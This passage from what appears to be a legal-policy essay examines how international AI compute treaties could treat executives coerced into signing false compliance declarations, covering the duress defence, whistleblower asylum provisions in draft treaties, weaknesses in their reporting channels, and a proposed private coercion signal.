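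Business law offers some evidence that leniency works. In 1993 the United States made it easier for the first company to report a price-fixing cartel to escape prosecution. The economist Nathan Miller found in 2009 that the authorities discovered more cartels immediately afterwards, and then fewer than before the change. This suggests that leniency helped to expose existing cartels and discouraged new ones. The effect on signers might be smaller, because they may fear the secret police, which companies in a cartel usually do not.

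These considerations favour a treaty that rules out the defence of superior orders, keeps the defence of duress, and protects people who signed false declarations and later come forward. A separate offence of staying silent once it is safe to speak would add some pressure to report the falsification, without punishing anyone for what they signed under threat.

### How reporting and asylum would narrow duress

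A plea of duress normally fails if the accused had a safe way out, so a treaty that creates one also narrows the defence. Several AI proposals would do this to some extent. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would require civilian developers to share evidence of suspected violations, and states to protect whistleblowers who report to a government or a trusted international body. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes highly feasible and suggest asylum guarantees and reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance.

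The most detailed draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, protects people who report falsified declarations. Whistleblowers could report anonymously. Member states would supply travel documents that guarantee safe passage and coordinate secure transit. The treaty would protect whistleblowers, their relatives and their close associates from retaliation, and would prohibit revealing a whistleblower's identity without permission.

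A prosecutor could use these provisions against an executive who pleads that she had no escape. He would try to show that she knew about the reporting channel (perhaps from contact details on the attestation form), that she had time to use it before the deadline, and that the people under threat could have left with her. But if the threat is to a brother who is already detained, travel documents would not help him, and a report might endanger him.

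Two provisions of the draft by Scher and colleagues would make the channel less safe than it looks. The treaty's technical body would have to give the United States and China all the information it received, unfiltered. An executive in either country who reported a hidden training run would therefore be sending her report to her own government. The body would have to protect her name, but her government might still identify her if only a few people knew the facts she described. The draft also allows a researcher's home state to oversee interviews with inspectors, and few people would mention a threat from the security service while their own government was listening.

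Drafters could exempt whistleblowers' reports from the sharing rule, at least when a report concerns the government that would receive it. They could also let inspectors interview signers abroad without officials present. The treaty could say that a reporting channel counts as a safe way out only if the prosecution proves that the signer could have used it without serious risk. That would change the rule in American federal courts, where defendants normally have to prove duress.

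The treaty body could also give each signer a private signal, such as a particular way of writing the date, to show that officials had forced the signature. A threatened executive could then report the coercion by signing, without travelling or contacting anyone. Officials who knew about the system might force her to reveal the signal. But if she had one and did not use it, a court would expect her to explain why.
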